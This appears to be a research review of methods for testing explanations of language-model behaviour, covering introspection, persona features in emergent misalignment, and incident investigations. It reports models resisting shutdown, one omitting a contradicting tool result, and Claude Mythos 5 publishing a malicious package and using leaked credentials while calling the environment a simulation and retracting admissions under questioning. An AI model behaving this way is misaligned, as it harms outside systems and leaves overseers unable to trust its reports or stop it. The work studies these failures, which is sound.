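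Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state it describes, and the model must not have inferred that state from its own earlier output. The model must also represent that it is in that state. Injecting a direction for "love" might make a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love" even if it doesn't represent that it is thinking about love. This is less likely to explain the model's answer when it is asked whether it detects an injected thought, because an impulse to write "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

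Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one, so their false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. Even in successful trials, the rest of the model's report may be confabulated. Opus 4.1 called the thought "overly intense", for example, and the experiment cannot verify that description.

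Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect an injection but not identify it, and that they guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". A self-report can therefore combine a true statement that something is there with an invented account of what it is. *Introspection or entropy*, another test of open models, accounts for this by counting only trials in which a model both reports an injection and names the right concept. It then subtracts how often the model reports an injection when there is none.

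Models may also detect more than they report. The following changes all increased detection:

- Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removed directions linked to refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.
- *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied an injection in its replies while its activations showed clear signs of detecting it. Giving the model accurate information about introspection in AI raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with 0.6% more false alarms.
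- Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained a small model to report injections. Its accuracy rose from 0.4% to 85% on concepts that were not in the training data, and false alarms fell from 6.7% to 0%.

A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it cannot detect a state. But a model that reports an injected concept may still be unable to report the two paths it uses for addition, because the injected concept is an artificial disturbance and the paths are part of the model's normal operation.

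### Which representations a model can report

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed an explanation of why models can report some of their internal states and not others. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a list of words that it makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

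J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would change the second, and E is the average over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates its usual effect on the final layer, and the model's output step converts the result into scores for words. Averaging removes effects specific to one text.

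Each word has its own direction in this lens, and typically only about 25 directions are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can describe. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model wrote it, and when they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model wrote "Rugby".

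They then split the model's representations of such concepts into two parts. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it moved the new item into the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Most of what a model represents about a concept therefore has little direct effect on what it reports.

Models can also use information without drawing on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

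In another test, the model continued a text and broke its lines at about the right length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The model had used one representation of the line's length to break lines and another to report it. The two addition paths may also work outside the J-space, as the line breaking did. If so, the model could not draw on them directly to explain its answer, and might describe the method taught in school instead.

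### Testing the Jacobian lens

To validate the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues used six sets of prompts with a known middle step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify a spider. On all six sets, the lens found the middle step more reliably than two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens omits the correction J_ℓ. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output and tends to show the answer instead of the middle step.

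Another experiment tested whether the model uses what the lens finds. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step (here, the animal) took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. This is evidence that the model identifies the animal first, and against the possibility that the swap worked only because the direction for "spider" resembles the one for "8".

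*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, finds the experiments on middle steps convincing overall. In a reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step for some prompts, so the resemblance explanation is harder to rule out there. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and report others that are not there. The lens also identifies concepts without showing how the model computed them. During an addition, for example, it might show a 15 but not whether the model carried the 1.

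A commenter on the review tested the lens on a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that follows hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour, while a method based on word counts scored 0.690. The lens did not win by the margin the commenter had set in advance. For now, the evidence supports using the lens to generate hypotheses more than using it to detect hidden influences.

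Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) reported that some text positions add noise to the lens's average. Their revised lens groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It finds intermediate steps more reliably, but most concepts without a one-word name are still hard to read.

### Whether the cause enters the explanation

When an explanation omits a hint, the model may have ignored the hint while writing it, or used the hint without mentioning it. The text alone cannot distinguish these cases. In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh proposed a standard for claims that a model's explanation draws on the real cause of its answer. Researchers start with a cause they have planted, such as the expert's opinion. They then intervene on the model's representation of it and measure the effect on the computation that produces the explanation:

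specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of a matched control

The control uses the same procedure but carries no information about which option the expert chose. The answer stays the same throughout, so only the explanation can change. On the main scale, an effect of 1 is as large as that of rewriting the prompt so that the expert chooses a different option.

Eftekharizadeh applied the standard to three common kinds of evidence. The first concerned whether a few components carried most of the expert's influence on the explanation. Those components did not clearly outperform random components of the same type.

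The second came from copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on the scale used for that test. Copying activations from a run in which the expert chose another option moved them by 0.189, so almost all of the effect did not depend on the expert's choice.

The third was a direction that predicted which option the expert had chosen. It accounted for 94–97% of the relevant variation in three models. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing this direction changed the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.0028, more than erasing a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Without that control, the result would have looked like evidence that the explanation used the expert's choice.

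One model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed a version of the third test in which researchers replace the direction's value instead of erasing it. The effect was only 0.00047. The change to the activations was roughly three times as large as in one control and twelve times as large as in the other, so the size of the change could explain the result. Altering the expert's choice also alters whether the expert agrees with the answer, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

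Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the tests did not establish a link between the cause and the explanation. The expert's opinion remained in the prompt, and the third test changed the activations at only one position, so the opinion could still have influenced the explanation in another way. The standard is also harder to apply outside controlled experiments. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, generated a statement that it had believed it was in a simulation, but nobody had planted that belief or measured its effect in advance.

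### When a task requires written reasoning

An incomplete account can still be useful if the model has to write down its reasoning to do the task. Following a hint takes little computation, so a model can do it without mentioning the hint. A harder problem may need more steps than the model can complete before it writes the next token. The model then has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so its chain of thought contains part of the computation.

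Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active directions in Sonnet 4.5's J-space and found that its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They conclude that the written steps carried information the model would otherwise have had to hold internally. Hint tests may therefore underestimate how much a chain of thought reveals about a long calculation or complicated plan.

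Researchers can check whether a model relies on its written reasoning by editing a step and seeing whether the answer changes, as Lanham and others did in 2023. But this test doesn't show where the step came from. In the cosine problem, the model wrote 0.8 and multiplied it by 5, so changing 0.8 to 0.6 would probably have changed the answer from 4 to 3. The model had obtained 0.8 by dividing the user's suggestion by 5, but it never wrote that down. A reader could therefore use the written steps to check the multiplication, but not to find out whether the suggestion had influenced the answer.

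## Tests of persona, archetype and emotion accounts

When OpenAI researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for writing insecure code or giving bad advice, its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". A model's account of itself can be false, so these remarks do not show that a persona caused the behaviour. Researchers have tested whether personas cause such behaviour by examining the network's internals, mostly in studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

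### Emergent misalignment and the hidden villain

Betley and others reported the effect in 2025 after training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites rates for this behavior of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley's group had fixed in advance.

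The result seemed to support a hidden-villain story because the training data contained insecure code but no villain, so the villain appeared to have been in the model already. A control made the story more convincing. When Betley's group presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggested that the intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

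However, the control is consistent with two explanations. One is that a malicious character always controlled the network and training exposed it. The other is that the network can portray many characters and training changed which one it portrays. Marks and colleagues defend the second explanation in their persona selection model. They argue that training makes the Assistant more like whoever would have written the training replies, and that someone who inserts security holes into code without being asked is probably malicious, subversive or sarcastic. If the user requests insecure code, the same reply only shows that the Assistant follows instructions. They compare this to a child who learns to bully when praised for bullying, but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play.

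*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI experiments relevant to the masked version, in which training hides a villainous character. The experiments included a GPT-4o model that had never had safety training. If safety training were the mask, this model should have behaved like a villain from the start. It scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly malicious. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version did. The test did not remove every possible mask, because OpenAI had still trained the model to answer as an assistant.

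### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features to find out what harmful training had changed inside GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after that training and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of replies coherent.

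The feature with the strongest effect responds mainly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and also to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a part. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering experiments give causal evidence of its effect. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced replies in the style of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment.

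The feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is only a correlation, but it could be useful as a warning, because the activity rose when 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, satire or descriptions of what not to do. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of bad behaviour in any of the trained models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures eight behaviours separately, also reports that models with similar overall misalignment rates can behave very differently. Explaining misalignment by a single bad character is therefore too simple, even if characters are the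 right kind of explanation.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. The table compares the effect of harmful training on three datasets with the effect of adding each model's strongest feature to a harmlessly trained model.

| Model | Label of strongest feature | Misaligned replies after steering | Misaligned replies after harmful training |
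|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

Steering could also repair a misaligned model. For example, strengthening a Llama feature for the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% after training on bad medical data had caused it. Random features from the same list of changed features almost never produced coherent misalignment, so the effect does not come from steering in general. But only about a fifth of the features that the researchers picked for having suspicious labels produced it.

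### Where the villains come from

Vetter and colleagues looked for the origin of 23 features that cause misalignment and that existed before the harmful training. They ran a million web documents through the models and found the ones that activated these features most strongly. Many were about villains, domination or abuse, while the sarcasm features responded to mockery on all sorts of topics. This evidence is correlational. It shows what the features respond to, but not how the models learned them, and nobody outside the companies knows whether these documents were in the training data.

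Vetter and colleagues then tested whether training models on the documents would cause misalignment. Human-written text did not reliably cause it. The highest rate was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's replies were incoherent. GPT-4o-mini also wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Training Gemma 3 27B on these produced up to 10.4% misalignment, with far fewer incoherent replies. Similar questions and answers based on random documents produced 4.0% with the same model and training setting.

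The villainous content therefore had an effect only when it was written as an assistant's replies. The persona selection model can explain this, because a story about a villain does not imply that the Assistant is one. But the rewriting changed the wording as well as the format, and Vetter and colleagues could not tell which mattered.

An experiment by Tice and others, cited by Marks and colleagues, provides more direct evidence about origins. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding more descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better. This is causal evidence that stories about AI can shape an assistant, though it does not identify which features are responsible.

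### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Researchers can also look for character traits without an SAE. Chen and others (2025) recorded a model's activations under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be kind, and took the difference as a "persona vector" for evil. They made similar vectors for sycophancy and for making things up. Steering with a vector produced the trait, which is causal evidence. Training data, instructions and examples in the prompt could all shift a model along the same vectors, which Marks and colleagues take as a sign that training and prompting select characters similarly.

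*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped a much wider range of characters. The researchers had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles varied most along a dimension with fantastical characters at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants and reviewers. The paper defines the assistant axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average for the other roles.

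Steering models away from the Assistant persona made them more likely to adopt other personas. One model, playing an economist, wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. The models did not share a monstrous persona, and some tended towards human characters while others tended towards nonhuman ones. The story that the Assistant is a mask over a monster gives no reason to expect this variation.

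Lu and colleagues also prevented models from moving too far from the Assistant by setting a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis as a vector of length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the minimum position. With a minimum of 5, the formula adds 3 units of v to an activation at position 2 and leaves one at position 7 unchanged. Applying the formula to several layers at once cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on capability tests.

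The evidence linking natural drift to harm is weaker and only correlational. Models stayed near the Assistant when helping with code and moved away in conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness. In a separate test, the further a role had moved a model from the Assistant, the more often it answered a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39–0.52. Distance doesn't fully explain the harm, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful replies.

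The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models along it, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This supports the persona selection model, in which post-training builds on characters the network can already portray. The persona selection model is a synthesis of such findings, so how well it is supported depends on the experiments behind it.

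### Removing a persona during training

If harmful training works by selecting a character, a model that cannot represent the character should not become misaligned. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, with an instruction that described the speaker first as dangerously reckless and then as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected how the speaker was described. These differences gave similar sets of directions for answers about medicine, finance, sport and code, and Nadaf combined the sets into one "persona subspace" before any harmful training.

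Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice. This reduced misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misalignment, and stronger steering produced more. These are the clearest causal results on the persona account because the directions came from a model that had not yet been misaligned.

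The removal also prevented the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on. Nadaf therefore cannot tell whether the intervention removed a disposition to misbehave or the ability to portray a bad character at all. Removing the directions only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so the finished model may also express misalignment in other ways. The experiment used one model that had already been post-trained, so it does not establish that the subspace comes from pretraining.

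Nadaf's results also weaken the original control. At the first step of training, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational purpose did. But after training, the models that had seen the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for those trained on the insecure code without that purpose. In this model, at least, giving the code an educational purpose did not prevent misalignment.

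### A damaged cast of characters

Harmful training might also damage the network's ability to portray characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models to answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different people, such as a Himalayan tour guide, ten times per question. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before the training, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. In all four model families, training on insecure code also made each character's answers less consistent, though much of this decline also occurred after training on secure code.

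The idea that the misaligned models are playing an evil Assistant doesn't easily explain these answers. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave care and fairness lower ratings. Most of the misaligned models, when not asked to play a character, still rated care and fairness highly, along with nearly everything else.

To look for a matching change inside the network, they gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 character descriptions and measured how many directions its activations varied along. They used the participation ratio:

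PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If four directions have equal variance, the ratio is 4, and if one direction has all the variance, it is 1. Shifting every character equally towards evil would leave the ratio unchanged. In the final layer it was 10.5% lower after insecure training than in the original model, and about 7 percentage points of that drop went beyond the change from secure training. Averaged over all layers, the extra drop was only about half a point.

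The comparison with secure code is causal evidence that the bad examples changed the answers. The evidence that a narrower range of activations produced the change is correlational, and it comes from one training run for each type of code. Costa and Vicente accept that the Assistant can become more villainous at the same time as the whole cast of characters becomes cruder.

### Explanations without a persona

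Minegishi and others (2026) explain emergent misalignment by superposition, which makes the directions of some features overlap. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along one adds 3 along the other. Training that strengthens a feature for insecure code could therefore also strengthen a nearby toxic feature, even if no character connects the two. According to Vetter and colleagues' summary of the finding, training data whose features lie close to toxic ones is more likely to cause misalignment.

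The overlap and persona accounts could be tested against each other with two training sets. One could consist of honest answers about poisons for a toxicology course, provided that their features lie near toxic ones. The other could consist of bland but deliberately misleading advice whose features lie further from toxic ones. Training on the first set should cause more misalignment if the cause is spillover between nearby features, as in the overlap account, while the second should cause more if the cause is a change of character, as in the persona account.

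Wyse and others (2025) suggest that misaligned models follow cues in a prompt more readily and also perceive hostile intent in harmless questions. A malicious answer would then be a misguided attempt to do what the user wants. If so, users who make their friendly intentions clear should get far fewer harmful answers. A model that had adopted a villain's persona would have no reason to give those users fewer harmful answers, except to avoid being caught.

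Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, carried out an experiment on which a persona account and a rival disagree. They argue that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before any harmful training, they measured each prompt's distance from that data:

d = 1 − cos(x, μ)

where x is the original model's activation for the prompt and μ is its average activation for the training prompts. They then trained the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, nearer prompts tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. This is partly a result of averaging scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reporting the layer with the highest correlation, though the pattern appeared in many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,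 also found that activations from before harmful training could predict a model's later alignment scores.

Li and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with models without that training that were either told to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. If harmful training simply switched on a general evil persona, distance should matter no more in the trained models than in the models told to be evil. The table gives the correlation between distance and evil answers.

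| Model | Trained on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

In three of the four models, training and the instruction produced clearly different patterns, which is evidence against a general switch to an evil persona. In Olmo, the two patterns were almost the same. The result also does not rule out a persona that appears only in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that showed no misalignment on standard tests but became misaligned when the prompt contained cues linked to the bad training data. A character tied to such cues would also appear more often on prompts similar to that data.

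Li and colleagues found further signs that the format of the data matters. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, roughly halved the resulting misalignment, even though the content was the same. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing its own direction reduced it to 1.3%. If both models had acquired the same evil character, stored in the same direction, either removal should have reduced misalignment.

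That seems to conflict with Nadaf's finding of a shared persona subspace, but the two studies used different models and methods. Nadaf extracted several directions before harmful training, while Li and colleagues extracted one afterwards. Applying both methods to the same models would show whether the findings actually conflict.

### How much of the Waluigi effect survives

These experiments support one claim from Nardo's Waluigi effect, that a small push can bring out a bad character that nobody described in the training examples. They support other parts of the idea less well.

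Wang and colleagues' experiments did not support Nardo's claim that training a model to be good makes the opposite easier to bring out. Models with and without safety training became about equally misaligned after learning from bad examples. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, the models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it.

The bad character is not the Assistant's exact opposite either. Moving away from the Assistant led to ghosts, poets and invented people with ordinary jobs. An angel and a demon both lay in that direction.

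Nardo also conjectured that once a conversation reaches the villain, it stays there. Nobody has tested this directly, but a model that had become stuck should depend less on what the user says next. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position on the assistant axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

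Training can also undo the change. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by training it on little more than 100 examples of secure code or good health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that, in its own experiments, such rapid repair was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. This makes the repair less secure, but it also counts against the idea that the model acquires a permanent villain persona.

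A weaker claim still holds. Networks can portray bad characters, and training or context can make those characters more likely, sometimes only when a particular cue appears.

### Emotion vectors

People also explain a model's behaviour by its emotions. Marks and colleagues report that Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and seemed to reason worse when it did. They doubt that post-training rewarded these expressions and think the network portrays the Assistant as a person who would have such feelings. The expressions alone do not show that an emotional state influences what the model does.

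In 2026, researchers at Anthropic studied emotion accounts using emotion vectors, which are directions in Claude's activations that represent emotions such as calm. They found that calm states could increase destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview, although the obvious story is that a calm model acts carefully and a desperate one acts rashly. Someone who relied on that story might have made the model calmer to improve its safety, and made it more dangerous instead.

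The finding counts against the obvious emotion account, but not all of them. A calm person may also be careless and delete a file without asking whether that is a good idea. But an account that can explain either result after the fact could not have been used to predict which would occur. To test the carelessness version, researchers could make the model calmer while requiring it to check the consequences of each action before taking it. If calm does harm by reducing caution, the requirement should remove most of the effect. If destructive actions remain just as common, the vector probably works in some other way, and "calm" may be a poor name for what it changes.

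### Whether a "villain" feature replaces the story

Calling a feature "toxic persona" does not replace the story about a villain. The label may be wrong, and even if it is right, the story predicts such a feature too, just as the story of a flattering chatbot predicts a sycophancy feature. The villain story also predicts that steering with the feature will make the model more villainous. The steering results support this story and make it more specific by identifying a state that researchers can measure and change.

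Only a result that a villain would not produce can displace the villain story. Li and colleagues came close to finding one when they added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight questions, in 200 different ways. The additions meant nothing, so a villain would have no reason to answer the versions of a question differently. Yet the average spread in evil scores between versions of a question was 52–74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model.

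Distance from the training data did not predict these changes either. Li and colleagues did better with a more detailed account. They fitted a direction in the original model's activations to the trained model's scores on other prompts, and it predicted the effect of the random tokens with correlations of 0.53–0.75. The direction does not refer to a character, but fitting it required the trained model's answers, so it could not have predicted the misalignment before training.

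Marks and colleagues could reply that the villain is still part of the explanation and that the random tokens affect how well the network plays it. They already attribute the effect of strange strings on chatbots to faults in how the network portrays a character, much as a character in a story might behave differently if its author were drunk. To support this reply, researchers would have to show that the tokens change the toxic persona feature's activity and that holding the feature steady removes most of the spread in the scores. If the spread remained, the villain would not explain why one version of a question gets a malicious answer and another does not.

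## Investigations of real incidents and puzzling behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the behaviour first and then looked for its cause. When a model does something alarming that nobody planned, investigators start with a transcript and a story that already seems to explain the behaviour. They still need a test that can distinguish that story from a rival explanation.

### Resisting shutdown

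In 2025, experimenters reported that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down while they were working through a set of tasks. That year, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions rather than self-preservation, the obvious explanation. The models had been instructed both to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown, but the prompt did not make clear which came first. Rewording it to give the shutdown clear priority removed most of the resistance.

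A model that wants to survive has as much reason to resist a clear instruction as an unclear one, so the result is evidence against self-preservation as the main cause. It doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival that gives way to a direct order. Rajamanoharan and Nanda reached their conclusion without interpretability tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published that December, treats this kind of minimal edit as a real test of understanding, because someone who has identified the right cause should be able to predict which small change will stop the behaviour.

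### Replies in Russian

Some early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. One of the prompts mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word had not caused the switch to Russian.

They also read descriptions of the model's activations generated by a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared, and portrayed the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. NLAs often invent details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted references to languages in five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. References to the language of the reply appeared well before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages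 stayed near zero, a difference that random invention would not produce.

At this point the explanation was still a story about a model with a fixed idea of where its user came from, but it gave the researchers something to look for in the training data. If some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, the model would have learned to search for faint signs of the original language and reply in it. The researchers later found such examples.

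The faulty data are consistent with the description of a model that guesses at its user's native language. They explain why it would guess, without appealing to a motive. Finding the data strongly supports the hypothesis because the hypothesis came first, though the direct test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the foreign replies disappear.

### A tool result that went unreported

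Another Opus 4.6 case looked more like dishonesty. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. Its instructions were to report results accurately, and they described tool outputs as hidden from the user, so the model seemed to be concealing something the user could not check.

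The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that number. They referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive.

The researchers checked the first part with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both this early result and the tool's output, but more strongly to the early result. The early result outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92.

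This is good evidence about where 491 came from, but it settles less about deception, because someone who trusts their own sum over a faulty calculator can still hide the disagreement. The timing of the NLA's references is weak evidence against a plan, since an NLA describes one layer and may miss things. Suppressing the early "91" features would test whether the model then reports 492, but would not explain why it did not mention the mismatch. That question is still open, and testers could investigate it by telling the model that users can see the tool's output. A model that was hiding the mismatch should then mention it more often, while one that had simply continued with its own answer should omit it about as often as before.

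### The simulation story

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during "capture-the-flag" security exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation.

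In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a much longer assessment. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had discovered a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. In a session of almost 1,900 actions, the model published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then used leaked credentials to get into a real security company's database. Throughout the session, the model generally called the environment a simulation in its written reasoning.

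The investigators read the model's reasoning, interrupted the transcript at various points to ask the model questions, applied interpretability tools, and resampled edited transcripts. In resampling, researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, change something the model has seen, and let the model continue many times to find out how often it acts the same way. In longer replays, another Claude model supplied the tool outputs, so nothing reached the real internet.

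Anthropic trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It was less sure of resampling and interpretability, since both are sensitive to technical choices and leave more room for interpretation. The July mistake came from reading the model's reasoning and largely accepting it as true. In September, Anthropic instead compared the reasoning with what the model wrote and did in other conditions.

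### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident separately and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as likely real. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only three outputs (about 1%) as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

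The two figures are not quite comparable. The copies had a direct question to answer, while the original model only sometimes raised the question. It also had a good reason to expect a simulation, because its prompt included a false statement about internet access. Even so, a fair reading of the evidence should have worn that expectation down. Suppose that the model begins 99% sure that everything is simulated, and that each output is twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. After n independent outputs, the odds in favour of the real internet are

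2ⁿ / 99

and seven outputs are enough to make it the likelier explanation. Real outputs are not independent, since a good replica would get many details right at once. But more evidence should at least have moved the model towards the truth.

The investigators interrupted the transcript at different points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online. It then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, a step that replaces the earlier part of a long transcript with a summary, although it had fallen after an earlier compaction. If the model had a settled belief about this, its answers should not have depended so much on how a summary presented earlier events.

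Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% for an ordinary question). When it conceded some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It took back the concession and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance of a real target at 5%, then called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%.

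These contradictions show that the model's answers cannot all be honest reports of one belief, but not which answers, if any, were honest. A model that tends to produce text consistent with its recent actions would also contradict itself under questioning. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### Changing the evidence

If the July story was right, and Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the targets were simulated, then evidence that they were real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by replaying the transcript from just before the model committed to publishing the package. In some replays, it added technical signs of the real internet, such as genuine certificate information, to the last tool output. With these signs added, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about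 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

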